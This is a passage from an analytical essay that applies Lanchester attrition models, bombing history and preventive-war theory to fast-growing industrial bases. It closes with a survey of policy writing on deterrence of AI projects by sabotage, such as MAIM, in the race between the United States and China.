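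In the earlier example with both coefficients at 1, the challenger wins after 2.5 years but loses about 135 weapons. If it will accept only 100 losses, it gives up after 16 months, although it would have won had it continued. If it makes 80 weapons a year instead of 60, it wins after 1.7 years with 98 losses. A side that can't tolerate losses should therefore commit more to a war, or stay out of it. Vandenbroucke finds that the stock such a side needs to win before giving up rises faster and faster as its enemy's stock grows, so its limit on losses makes an arms race increasingly expensive.

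Japan's strategy in 1941 relied on this kind of ending. Its leaders knew they couldn't outproduce the United States and hoped heavy early losses would persuade Americans to negotiate. Historians often say Japan's leaders underestimated the losses Americans would accept. Vandenbroucke adds that American production made the plan less likely to work, because a country that can replace its ships and destroy the enemy's takes longer to reach any given limit. An incumbent that hoped to frighten a fast-growing challenger into surrender could make the same mistake.

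A weapon in Vandenbroucke's model includes its crew, and his evidence for a limit on acceptable losses concerns public reactions to casualties. If robots did most of the fighting, a government might accept the loss of far more weapons before seeking peace, and the war would be more likely to continue until one side ran out.

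## What happens when production grows during the war and factories can be destroyed?

A smaller side whose factories multiply during a war can beat a larger one, but only if it survives until the new weapons arrive. When weapons destroy one another much faster than factories multiply, growth hardly changes the outcome. Bombing the factories sets a fast-growing base back only briefly, since one that doubles every year takes a year to recover from losing half its factories. In a close war, though, losing a tenth of its factories could reverse the result.

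### Adding growth to the equations

Vandenbroucke's victory condition assumes constant production, which poorly describes an industrial power at war. According to *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, the United States made 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943, doubling output every five and a half months. Its aircraft factories grew from 13 million square feet of floor space before the war to more than 167 million.

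Suppose each side's production starts at P weapons a year and grows at the rate g:

dS/dt = −a_L × L + P_S × e^(g_S × t)

dL/dt = −a_S × S + P_L × e^(g_L × t)

MacKay notes that Lanchester's equations stay easy to solve when exponential growth is added. *A War of Area Attrition and Aimed Attack Properties of Optimal Strategies* cites a 1980 study by K. M. Mjelde of a war in which the supply of weapons declines. But no published study seems to have applied the equations to two growing industries. The victory condition and examples below are therefore original calculations, and nobody has tested them against a real war.

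The important quantity is λ = √(a_S × a_L), which equals a when both sides' weapons are equally good. *On Liouville's Normal Form for Lanchester-Type Equations of Modern Warfare* (Taylor, 1978) calls it the "intensity of combat" because a battle ends sooner when λ is larger.

Let B = √a_S × S − √a_L × L be the challenger's lead in fighting strength. Multiplying the first equation by √a_S and the second by √a_L, then subtracting, gives

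dB/dt = λ × B + √a_S × P_S × e^(g_S × t) − √a_L × P_L × e^(g_L × t)

Without production, any lead would grow at the rate λ. A weapon that arrives t years into the war has missed that much growth, so it counts for only e^(−λt) as much as a weapon in the initial stock. Adding up all future production with these weights gives P/(λ − g), provided g is less than λ. While both sides still have weapons, the lead moves in the challenger's favour in the long run if

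**√a_S × (S0 + P_S/(λ − g_S)) > √a_L × (L0 + P_L/(λ − g_L))**

Investors use the same sum to value a company with growing profits, with an interest rate in place of λ. The table shows how many months of a side's initial production the formula adds to its stock.

| Intensity of combat (λ, per year) | Constant production | Production doubling every year | Production doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
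| 0.28 | 43 months | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 12 months | 39 months | no limit |
| 3.65 | 3.3 months | 4.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 12 | 1.0 months | 1.1 months | 1.1 months |

"No limit" means that production grows faster than its weight declines, so production matters more the longer the war lasts. If one side's production growth rate exceeds both λ and the enemy's growth rate, that side will win as long as it survives.

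Real wars have fallen near both ends of this range. Vandenbroucke's coefficients for the Pacific War imply a λ of about 0.28 a year before the battle of Leyte Gulf and 0.62 after it, and Bellany's estimate for the Western Front is 0.32. Tank warfare can be far more intense. Israel lost about 1.1 per cent of its tanks per day in the 1973 war. Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Mobilization*, consider 1 per cent a day a reasonable assumption for an intense war between major powers. If two equal forces destroyed each other's tanks at that rate, λ would be 3.65 a year. Doubling production every year would have greatly changed the naval war in the Pacific, but in this tank war it would add less than a month's production to a side's strength.

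### Surviving until the new weapons arrive

Suppose both attrition coefficients are 1 a year. The challenger starts with 50 weapons and makes 30 a year, while the incumbent starts with 100 and makes none. If the challenger's production stays constant, the formula gives it a strength of 80 against the incumbent's 100, and it loses its last weapon after about 11 months. If its production doubles every year, its strength is 148 and it wins.

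| Years | Challenger's weapons | Incumbent's weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 82 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1.3 | 7 | 73 |
| 2.0 | 25 | 63 |
| 2.5 | 70 | 41 |
| 2.9 | 140 | 0 |

The challenger wins, but only after falling to 7 weapons against 73, and it needs an initial stock of at least 47 to survive that low point. If it started with 40, the formula would still favour it by 138 to 100, but it would run out of weapons within ten months. The formula describes where the balance is heading and does not account for a side being wiped out first.

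A challenger in a ten-to-one race would be in much greater danger. Suppose it has 10 weapons and makes 10 a year, with production doubling every six months, while the incumbent has 100 and makes 100 a year, with production doubling every year. The challenger's growth rate is 1.386 per year, which exceeds λ, so there is no limit to what its production could eventually contribute. But it loses everything in under six weeks, after building only one new weapon.

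The same challenger could win a slower war. If each weapon destroyed only one enemy weapon every ten years, the challenger's stock would never fall below 10, and it would destroy the incumbent's last weapon after about eight years. Production would have to double 16 times, which is more than any base on Earth is likely to manage. Unaimed fire, which follows the linear law, would also help the challenger. With equally good weapons, its stock would catch up with the incumbent's after 4.3 years, as long as the incumbent did not attack its factories before then.

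### How long countries take to replace their weapons

Existing armed forces have very large stocks of weapons compared with what their factories make. Cancian and colleagues calculated how long American industry would need to replace the country's stock of each major weapon. For 38 large programmes, the average was 13.8 years with factories working one shift, five days a week. At the highest rate that existing factories could reach, it was 8.4 years, up from 6.6 in 1999. Many factories lack the tools and space to triple production by running three shifts a day.

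These averages are approximate because the budget documents behind them contain many errors. For example, one satellite programme's yearly capacity was entered as its monthly capacity. Cancian and colleagues corrected the errors they could and left out nine programmes with implausible figures.

If a stock equals 8.4 years of output and λ is 1, constant production adds 12 per cent to a side's initial strength. If production doubles every year, it adds 39 per cent. The outcome of a war fought soon after production began to grow would therefore depend mostly on the weapons each side already had.

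Growth would greatly shorten replacement times if the war lasted long enough. If output grows continuously at an annual rate g, a stock worth N years of present output takes ln(1 + gN)/g years to replace. The first column of figures below comes from Cancian and colleagues, and the other two apply this formula. The figures for ships leave out the time between contract and delivery, which is ten years for an aircraft carrier.

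| American weapons | Years to replace at the highest present rate | If production doubled every year | If production doubled every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major programmes, excluding ships | 8.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Missiles and munitions | 6.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Ground systems | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Large surface warships | 32 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Aircraft carriers | 44 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

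Wheeled vehicles are relatively quick to replace because civilian factories make similar products. An automated base would have to produce trucks and robots in large numbers anyway, so it might replace weapons that resembled them faster than these averages suggest.

In a war, production has to replace losses rather than the whole stock. If all 15 American armoured brigades were in combat and lost 1 per cent of their tanks a day, they would lose 390 tanks a month, while factories working at their highest rate could make 29 a month. Cancian and colleagues estimate that tanks from training units and repair shops would keep the brigades at full strength for about two months. By the tenth month, 158 tanks would be left, enough for two brigades. Production would have to double nearly four times to match the initial losses. At one doubling every six months, that would take almost two years, and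 the army would run out of tanks first.

### What it takes to stop a base from growing

If an attack destroys a fraction f of an industrial base, the surviving share is 1 − f. The number of doublings needed to restore the base is log2(1/(1 − f)), so

**setback = D × log2(1/(1 − f))**

An industrial base that loses half its capacity is set back one doubling time, and one that loses 90 per cent is set back 3.3. Recovering from the 90 per cent loss takes 3.3 years if the base doubles every year and 1.7 years if it doubles every six months.

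When a challenger loses factories, its overtaking of the incumbent is delayed by longer than the repairs take, because the incumbent keeps growing in the meantime. If the challenger doubles every six months and the incumbent every year, a 90 per cent loss to the challenger delays overtaking by 3.3 years.

The formula assumes that the damage is spread evenly across the base. In the toy economy of steelworks and machine works, 60 of the 100 machines make steel. If an attacker destroyed only those 60, the formula would give a setback of 1.3 doublings. But if the other 40 machines could not make steel, growth would stop. Destroying all the plants that make one essential part has the same effect as an embargo on that part, except that no trading partner can undermine it.

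To hold a base at a constant size, an attacker must destroy it at its growth rate, g. The attacker must destroy 5.6 per cent of the base every month if it doubles yearly, and 10.9 per cent if it doubles every six months.

An attacker might only be able to destroy a fixed amount each year. Suppose a base starts at a size of 100 and would otherwise double yearly. An attacker that destroys 80 units a year eliminates the base after 2.9 years. One that destroys 60 delays the first doubling to 3.1 years, but the second takes only 1.5 more, and after that the attacks have little effect. At the starting size, the base shrinks if the attacker destroys more than 69 units a year and grows if it destroys less. A slightly weaker campaign, or one that starts a little too late, could fail completely unless the attacker's own forces also grow.

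Even slight damage can decide a close war. In the war that the challenger won after 2.9 years, destroying a tenth of its factories on the first day would have defeated it. In peacetime the same damage would have set its growth back by less than two months.

Modest damage can also be decisive in Bellany's model, where each side's economy limits the forces it can support. Bellany argues that a stalemate at the front frees forces to attack the enemy's economy and transport, which lowers the enemy's limit. In the earlier example with limits of 60 and 100, the weaker side would lose if attacks lowered its limit by a sixth, to 50. Bellany's main example is the Gulf War, in which an embargo and weeks of bombing weakened Iraq's supplies before the ground war began. *War Duration* doubts that other readers would have drawn the same conclusions from the equations.

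Bellany mentions that economies can grow in wartime but keeps the limits fixed. If the weaker side's limit doubled every year, it would recover that lost sixth in about three months. The attacker would have to win at the front within that time or keep bombing.

### German industry under attack

The Allied bombing of Germany is the best-documented attempt to stop a growing war industry. Davies notes in *Graph(s) of the week* that German military production grew 5.5 per cent a month for 18 months from the start of 1942, a doubling time of about 13 months. Growth stopped in mid-1943, when bombers, most of them British, attacked the industrial cities of the Ruhr. German planners had expected to speed up production in the second half of that year and had enough raw materials to do so. Davies concludes that the bombing was effective.

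According to Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction*, the official index of armaments production was set at 100 when Albert Speer became armaments minister in early 1942. In February 1944 it was at 230, with no sustained increase since July 1943, but by July 1944 it had reached 330.

If the earlier growth had continued from July 1943, the index would have reached 330 by about the beginning of February 1944. German production was therefore seven months behind its earlier trend in February 1944 and a little over five months behind in July. According to the setback formula, a seven-month delay is equivalent to losing 31 per cent of a base that doubles every 13 months.

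The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) judged the attacks on cities much less effective. It studied ten bombed cities in detail and found that production usually recovered substantially within a few weeks. It concluded that British raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 had not substantially affected German war production. Most factories stood on the edges of cities and suffered little damage. Even in attacks on specific factories, only about 20 per cent of the bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

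Davies could still be partly right despite these findings. Raids that did little lasting damage could have slowed growth if repairs took workers and materials away from expansion, although the Survey thought Germany could spare the workers. The timing suggests that the raids slowed growth but doesn't prove it, because Germany also suffered defeats at Kursk and in Italy that summer.

Germany recovered easily partly because it had a lot of spare capacity. Many factories worked only one shift, and managers could replace damaged machines with idle ones. An automated base that ran its plants day and night would have no such reserve. It could build new machines much faster than wartime Germany, but only if the industries that make machines survived.

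This spare capacity also makes Germany an imperfect test of the formula. The Survey attributes the growth in armaments mainly to better use of existing industry, so armaments production could double in 13 months without the whole industrial base doubling. The index may also overstate the growth because it included repaired equipment.

The bombing also grew. The Royal Air Force dropped 46,000 tons of bombs in 1941 and 676,000 in 1944, doubling about every nine months, faster than German armaments production ever grew under Speer. In the last months of the war, heavier attacks knocked out the German steel industry and badly damaged the electricity supply. The Survey could not separate the effect of the late city raids from the other causes of the collapse in production. In the long run, a growing industrial base is therefore safe from a bomber force of fixed size, but not from one that doubles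 faster than the base does.

### More aircraft, fewer pilots

The fate of the German air force shows why rapid production growth may not be enough. From 20 to 25 February 1944, thousands of American bombers attacked all the major German aircraft factories. Output still rose from 1,323 aircraft in February to 3,538 in September, doubling about every five months.

Over the same period, American escort fighters inflicted losses that *The Wages of Destruction* calls "utterly unsustainable". Germany lost a third of its fighters in February, more than half in March, and 43 to about 50 per cent each month from April to June.

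Germany's factories could replace its planes, but it could not replace its trained pilots. In the first five months of 1944, it lost as many fighter pilots, killed or disabled, as it had in its entire force. A country that built autonomous aircraft would not need pilots, so it would gain more from faster production.

Much of the increase in production came from decisions made before the attacks. Even the simplest fighter took six months to build from raw materials, so measures taken in February could not have their full effect until August. The air ministry had obtained 560,000 extra workers during 1943. Speer also told journalists that he had moved capacity from tank production to aircraft, which did not enlarge the industrial base as a whole. The expansion relied heavily on forced labour, including concentration camp prisoners, thousands of whom died.

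### The war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a more recent but less complete test. Ćorić and Smiljanić (2025), in *Economic Sustainment in Attritional Warfare*, measure how long Russia can keep fighting by subtracting its losses from its military production. They conclude that its strategy of attrition may be approaching a breaking point. This is evidence that production and losses have to be considered together, but subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much factory capacity Ukrainian strikes have destroyed.

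War-related production has grown slowly compared with the rates in a doubling-time race. By Denain and Rivière's figures, world output of small piloted drones doubled in 30 months, and American and European output of artillery shells doubled in 16. If λ were 1, drone production growing at this rate would count for 1.4 times as much as constant production, and shell production for 2.1 times as much. Neither growth rate is specific to Russian or Ukrainian industry, so they don't show which side gained more from growth.

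### When to switch from factories to weapons

A side that expects a war must decide when to stop expanding its factories and start making weapons. Suppose it knows that war will begin in T years. It builds only factories for the first s years and only weapons after that. If each unit of capital can make w weapons a year, and K0 is the initial capital, its stock when the war begins is

weapons = w × K0 × e^(gs) × (T − s)

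Switching later gives it more factories but less time to use them. The stock is largest when the derivative with respect to s is zero, which happens when

**T − s = 1/g = 1.44 × D**

At growth rate g, a new factory takes 1/g years to produce output equal to the resources used to build it. If the war is closer than that, using those resources to make weapons directly produces more weapons. A base that doubles every year should therefore switch from building factories to making weapons 17 months before the war, and one that doubles every six months should switch a little under nine months before. With five years' notice, a base that doubles yearly would have 3.4 times as many weapons as if it had made only weapons from the start.

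A country can follow the rule only if it knows the date, and few do. The table shows what happens to a base that doubles every year and switches 17 months before the expected date.

| When the war begins | Weapons compared with the plan | Weapons compared with the best plan for the actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months early | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year early | 31% | 61% |
| 6 months early | 65% | 92% |
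| On the expected date | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months late | 135% | 95% |
| 1 year late | 169% | 85% |
| 2 years late | 239% | 60% |

It makes little difference if the war begins six months earlier or later than expected, but if it begins 17 months early, the country has no new weapons. A late war is much less dangerous, since the country only has fewer weapons than it could have had. A side that is unsure of the date should therefore switch early. The first weapons also matter more than the formula assumes. In the earlier example, a challenger that starts with 47 weapons would win, while one that starts with 46 would lose everything.

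Factories also need time to switch to making weapons. In the First World War, Cancian and colleagues note, American industry typically took 12 to 18 months from the first order for artillery to production in quantity. The army relied on British and French equipment until late 1918 and never got enough of some American weapons, such as tanks. If weapons arrive a year after the switch, the switch has to come a year earlier, so a base that doubles yearly would need to start switching nearly two and a half years before the war. Factories that could change from making robots to making weapons by loading new instructions would avoid most of this delay.

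Germany made a different mistake about timing, because Hitler planned for short campaigns. According to the Strategic Bombing Survey, by September 1941 he was so confident of defeating the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in war production. Germany's armaments output was generally lower than Britain's in 1940 and 1941, and Germany didn't attempt full production until after its defeat at Moscow.

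A similar rule applies to how armed forces should divide their efforts during a war. *On Isaac's War Game of Attrition and Attack Using Dynamic Programming Approach* (Benghebrid, Bouremani and Benterki, 2024) studies a game that Rufus Isaacs published in 1965. Two countries make weapons at constant rates, and each divides its force between destroying the enemy's weapons and fighting at the front. The war ends on a known date, and each side wants its force at the front, added up over the whole war, to be larger than the enemy's.

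Let c be the number of enemy weapons that one weapon can destroy in a year. The equations imply that the side with the more effective weapons should send all its weapons to the front when 1/c years remain. Before then, destroying enemy weapons is the better choice because each one destroyed will be missing from the front for the rest of the war. Attacks on factories should also become less worthwhile near the end, because the weapons those factories would have made would arrive too late to fight.

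A country can also keep expanding its factories after the fighting starts. In the growing-production model, a resource put into new factories eventually yields g/λ times as much fighting strength as the same resource put into weapons, where g is the growth rate of the industrial base and λ is the intensity of combat. Expansion is therefore worthwhile only if g is greater than λ and the country already has enough weapons to survive. In a war as slow as the Pacific war, a country whose base doubled every year would do better to keep building factories for some time, but in a tank war with losses of 1 per cent a day, it should put everything into weapons immediately.

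## Would the larger side strike in time?

In a race that lasts several years, the larger side would probably have time to strike but might not do so. Since 1945, states have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker rivals, but the United States debated attacking the Soviet and Chinese programmes and did not attack either. A faster race gives the larger side a stronger reason to attack and less time to decide.

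### The strike window

The strike window is the overtaking time minus the time the incumbent needs to notice the challenger's faster growth, judge how dangerous it is and act. The table shows the window for three races in which the incumbent starts ten times larger.

| Doubling times (challenger, incumbent) | Overtaking time | Window if responding takes 3 months | Window if it takes 1 year | Window if it takes 4 years |
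|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years, 1 year | 13.3 years | 13.0 years | 12.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 6 months, 1 year | 3.3 years | 3.1 years | 2.3 years | none |
| 2 weeks, 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 2 days | none | none |

The third race is hypothetical, since nobody has shown that a whole industrial base could double within weeks.

These windows are generous, because they stay open until the two sides are equal. An incumbent that wanted to be at least twice as large when it attacked would lose four years of the window in the slowest race, one year in the middle one and four weeks in the fastest. It might also need to build weapons first. If the incumbent in the middle race took a year to decide and then 17 months to arm, it would be less than twice the challenger's size when it attacked, even if making weapons hadn't slowed its growth.

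### Why a promise of restraint wouldn't help

War destroys things both sides want, so they should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting. The challenger could promise never to use its later strength against the incumbent, but once it was stronger, nobody could make it keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that it can cause war even when each side knows everything about the other, if power shifts far and fast enough. He lists different rates of economic growth as one possible cause of such a shift.

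His condition for war takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 1 a year. Let p be the incumbent's chance of winning a war today, Δ the amount by which that chance will soon fall, and d the share of the prize that war would destroy. If the incumbent fights now, it can expect p × (1 − d) a year. If it waits, the challenger's chance of winning rises to 1 − p + Δ, and the challenger will then accept no less than (1 − p + Δ) × (1 − d). The incumbent can keep only the rest. If it cares enough about the future, it prefers to fight now when

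**Δ × (1 − d) > d**

Whether war is worthwhile for the incumbent depends on how much its chance of winning is about to fall compared with how much war would destroy, not on how high that chance is now. Since Δ can't exceed 1, a war that destroyed more than half of the prize would never be worth fighting under this condition.

Applying this to a race requires a contest function, a rule that converts the two sides' strengths into their chances of winning. The simplest makes each side's chance equal to its share of their total strength, so a side with a ten-to-one lead has a 10 in 11 chance of winning. The table shows the 3.3-year race, assuming that strength is proportional to industrial size and that the sides can renegotiate once a year.

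| Years into the race | Incumbent's lead | Its chance of winning | Fall over the next year | War is worthwhile if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 8 points | 7% |
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 12 points | 11% |
| 2 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% | 16 points | 14% |
| 3 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% | 17 points | 15% |

The incumbent loses 8 points when its lead falls from 10:1 to 5:1, and 17 when it falls from 2:1 to 1:1. Its motive to attack therefore grows as it becomes less able to win. The pattern is stronger if strength depends on the square of size, as in Lanchester's model of aimed fire. The incumbent then loses 3 points from the first change and 30 from the second.

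An incumbent that is sure it will eventually fight should attack at once, because every year of waiting lowers its chance of winning. But if it decides each year whether to wait another, it will find that waiting does the least harm at the beginning, when it would be most likely to win.

Whether the incumbent would attack depends as much on the speed of the race as on the size of its lead. In a slow race it has plenty of time to attack but little reason to, because its chance of winning falls slowly. In the 13.3-year race, that chance never falls by more than about 4 percentage points in a year, so even a war that destroyed a twentieth of the prize wouldn't be worthwhile. If the incumbent doubled every 30 years and the challenger every 15, the chance would at first fall by only a fifth of a point a year. In the race with doublings of two and four weeks, it would fall from 91 per cent to almost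 zero within a year.

The value of d is harder to estimate than the shift in power. Fast growth would soon replace lost factories, but not the people killed. The incumbent would also lose its trade with the challenger, and perhaps with the challenger's partners.

Powell also describes a reason to fight that doesn't depend on broken promises. A state might attack because keeping up its defences forever would be a greater burden than trying to remove the threat. This could apply to an incumbent that had to divert more and more of its industry to weapons to deter a growing challenger, since doing so would also slow its own growth.

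### What leading powers have done

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. According to Gentile, the idea of a preventive war became widespread among American planners, though leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. They also doubted that such a war would work. The historian Holloway cites a May 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which found that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

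The Chinese programme better shows how long a decision can take. Mao Zedong ordered work on a bomb in 1955, and the United States knew about it by 1959, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). American intelligence agencies correctly expected a test in 1963 or 1964. Documents described by the National Security Archive (2001) show that President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the Chinese sites or sending paramilitary forces to destroy them.

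The debate continued under President Johnson in early 1964. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. The Joint Chiefs studied military options, including nuclear ones, and American officials asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but it wasn't interested. China tested its bomb that October.

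A US Defense Department report quoted in The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* warned that any serious conflict with a nuclear China could kill 100 million people. But the risks of attacking were also huge, and some US officials thought the bomb would mainly protect China. A State Department study of October 1963, cited by the National Security Archive, described the bomb's military value as that of a deterrent against attack on Chinese territory.

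Nine years passed between Mao's order to build a nuclear bomb and China's first test, and the United States took up to four of those years to find out about the program. An incumbent that moved at this pace would still be debating whether to strike when a 3.3-year race ended. In a 13.3-year race, after nine years, it would still have about four left.

Israel acted much faster against a weaker opponent. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which France had agreed to supply in the mid-1970s and which had not yet started operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the reactor was a single target. After the raid, Iraq went on to pursue nuclear weapons in secret and on a larger scale.

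In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly to stop a nuclear programme that no longer existed. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* treats the invasion as a preventive war caused by uncertainty, although some of his readers dispute that the Bush administration was uncertain.

These four cases are too few to give a probability, and all concern weapons programmes rather than economic growth. Levy notes that historians have found preventive thinking behind many earlier decisions to go to war, and that the specific dispute often mattered less than the shift in power. Still, the nuclear cases suggest that a challenger's ability to strike back and the number of targets an attacker must hit matter more than how alarmed the attacker is.

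### Seeing the growth and agreeing on what it means

An industrial base that doubled every year would be hard to overlook. It would need new mines, power plants and construction sites, and satellites could detect its waste heat. Even with Binder's lightweight solar panels, each additional terawatt would take about 25,000 square kilometres of land, roughly the area of Sicily. Its trade would also change as machinery and metals took up more of its output.

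The growth rate is harder to measure than the size. Suppose the incumbent can detect a change once the challenger has gained 19 per cent on it, which is a quarter of a doubling. That takes a year in the 13.3-year race, three months in the 3.3-year race and one week in the 13-week race. Each is about 7.5 per cent of the overtaking time, so noticing need not take up a larger share of a faster race. Judging and acting don't speed up in the same way, because a government that has to persuade its parliament and allies can't do so in a week, however fast factories are doubling. AI advisers might shorten the analysis, but people would probably still want to make the decision themselves.

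The incumbent also has to guess how long the growth will last. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that most models of preventive war predict too many wars because they assume that states can foresee shifts in power. States instead estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. A year into the 3.3-year race, the incumbent is still five times larger, and officials who expected growth to slow would see little reason to act.

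A side may know how much its rival is building without knowing what it is for. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are so similar that verifying a treaty would expose military and economic secrets. Miles Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell from visible signs alone whether computers serve civilian or military purposes. The same problem would arise with a factory that could make delivery robots one month and combat drones the next.

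Scholars dispute whether better information would prevent war. Monteiro and Debs argue in *Known Unknowns* that peace prevails when everyone can see a military build-up. Weapons programmes take years to pay off, so a stronger state can threaten to strike before they do, and the weaker state never starts one. War becomes possible when a state might be building in secret, because its rivals may then attack without proof. But in Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain moved towards war as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it became more confident that he was someone it would rather fight than satisfy.

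Monteiro and Debs also think that large, rapid shifts in power nearly always come from decisions to arm, not from uneven economic growth. Kocher's example is the 1980s, when the Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to America's without seeming a military threat. This fits the past, but those economies took decades to double. If growth alone could reverse a ten-to-one advantage in seven years, an incumbent might treat a rival's factories much as it now treats a weapons programme. It would then have to threaten war over something the challenger could truthfully call economic development.

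Trade would add to the delay. The incumbent's companies would be selling machines to the challenger and buying cheap goods from it, so they would lobby against a break in relations. Allies that depended on the same trade might refuse to provide military bases or support. Above all, a nuclear-armed challenger could retaliate. According to the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has thought dominance achievable or safe.

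### Deterrence by sabotage

An incumbent has options short of open war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return.

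Saboteurs could start with cyberattacks and move up to more violent methods if those failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists corrupting a rival's AI models as one step and destroying data centres or chip supply chains as an extreme one. It says a regime of such sabotage may arise by default. The threat alone might make governments hold back.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims about the United States and China. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important area.)

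- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI. Delaney gives this a 70 per cent chance.
- If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. He gives this 60 per cent.
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this 60 per cent as well.

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent. They are personal guesses, and Delaney acknowledges that they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects America to hit back. His breakdown is more useful than the combined figure because it shows how many separate judgements a deterrence regime depends on.

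A common criticism is that there is no clear line to defend. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a country can enlarge its data centres a little at a time, and no single step would obviously justify an attack. Delaney replies that ambiguity can also deter, and that a state can show its limits by starting with small attacks. That would give both sides time to negotiate, but each small attack could provoke a larger response than the attacker intended.

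Others prefer not to rely on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little, and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons. They don't try to win the race or slow it down.

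A more recent paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), suggests that sabotage could become routine instead of remaining a threat. It models the American-Chinese race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In the model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons or the option to strike first makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers to both countries, such as the spread of AI to other actors or the loss of control over it.

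### From data centres to factories

The case for deterrence by sabotage is weaker for industry than for AI projects. Advanced computing is concentrated in a few large sites, and damaging them could interrupt development of a particular AI system. An industrial base consists of thousands of mines, power plants and factories, most of which can keep working when others stop. If the base doubles every six months, an attacker would have to destroy half of it to delay it by six months, the threshold Delaney uses.

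Cyberattacks would also do less lasting damage. They might stop a factory for days or weeks, but its machines would survive. To set back heavy industry, an attacker would soon have to use missiles or explosives, so the early, deniable steps that make gradual escalation possible would be less useful. It would be even harder to define a forbidden act, since every growing country builds steelworks.

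The first exception is any essential part that only a few plants make, and advanced chips are the most likely example. The other is the computers that direct the robots. If a few data centres ran most of the factories, disabling them could idle the whole base, but only until the owners restored control. Sabotage would therefore be most effective early in a race, while the challenger still had few chip factories and data centres.

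This is also when the incumbent has the least reason to fear the challenger. By the time the challenger looked dangerous, it might have many of each.

### How likely is an attack?

The argument that an attack is likely depends on what leaders believe will happen if they wait. LawAI suggests that a country with the only AGI could defeat any other country, perhaps all of them together, and might attack before its rivals caught up. Brundage warns that a state could also feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. In either case, leaders might act on a mistaken belief. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Brundage, argues that expectations about AI matter more for stability than what AI can actually do.

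According to a RAND study discussed in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and a decisive, lasting advantage for the winner. Estimates that industry could double every year might therefore make war more likely if governments believed them, even if the estimates were wrong.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In a doubling-time race, that would mean an incumbent with automated factories attacking a challenger that was about to build its own. The incumbent would then have its best chance of winning and the fewest sites to destroy.

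In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even enormous economic growth would give a country little ability to conquer or coerce a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is tiny, but no larger power can safely invade it. An incumbent with such weapons would lose influence when a challenger passed it, but probably not its independence, so it would have less reason to risk a war to stay ahead. This would not reassure its leaders if they feared that new technology would make those weapons useless.

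The incumbent might also learn that the challenger is not hostile. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know a rising one's intentions. Limited containment short of war makes it less rewarding for a hostile rival to pretend to be friendly. Friendly behaviour then becomes better evidence of friendly aims, so the declining state can avoid war even when power is shifting greatly. Restrictions on chip exports might serve this purpose in a race, though a challenger could easily read them as the start of an attempt to stop it.

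The danger of attack therefore depends heavily on who the challenger is. A large nuclear-armed state would probably face embargoes and sabotage before bombing, and neither would be certain to stop it. A small state without nuclear weapons or a protector, whose industry was still concentrated in a few places, would be closer to Iraq's position in 1981. A company would be even easier to stop if the government where it operated wanted to. Officials could seize its factories or cut off its electricity within days, without starting a war.
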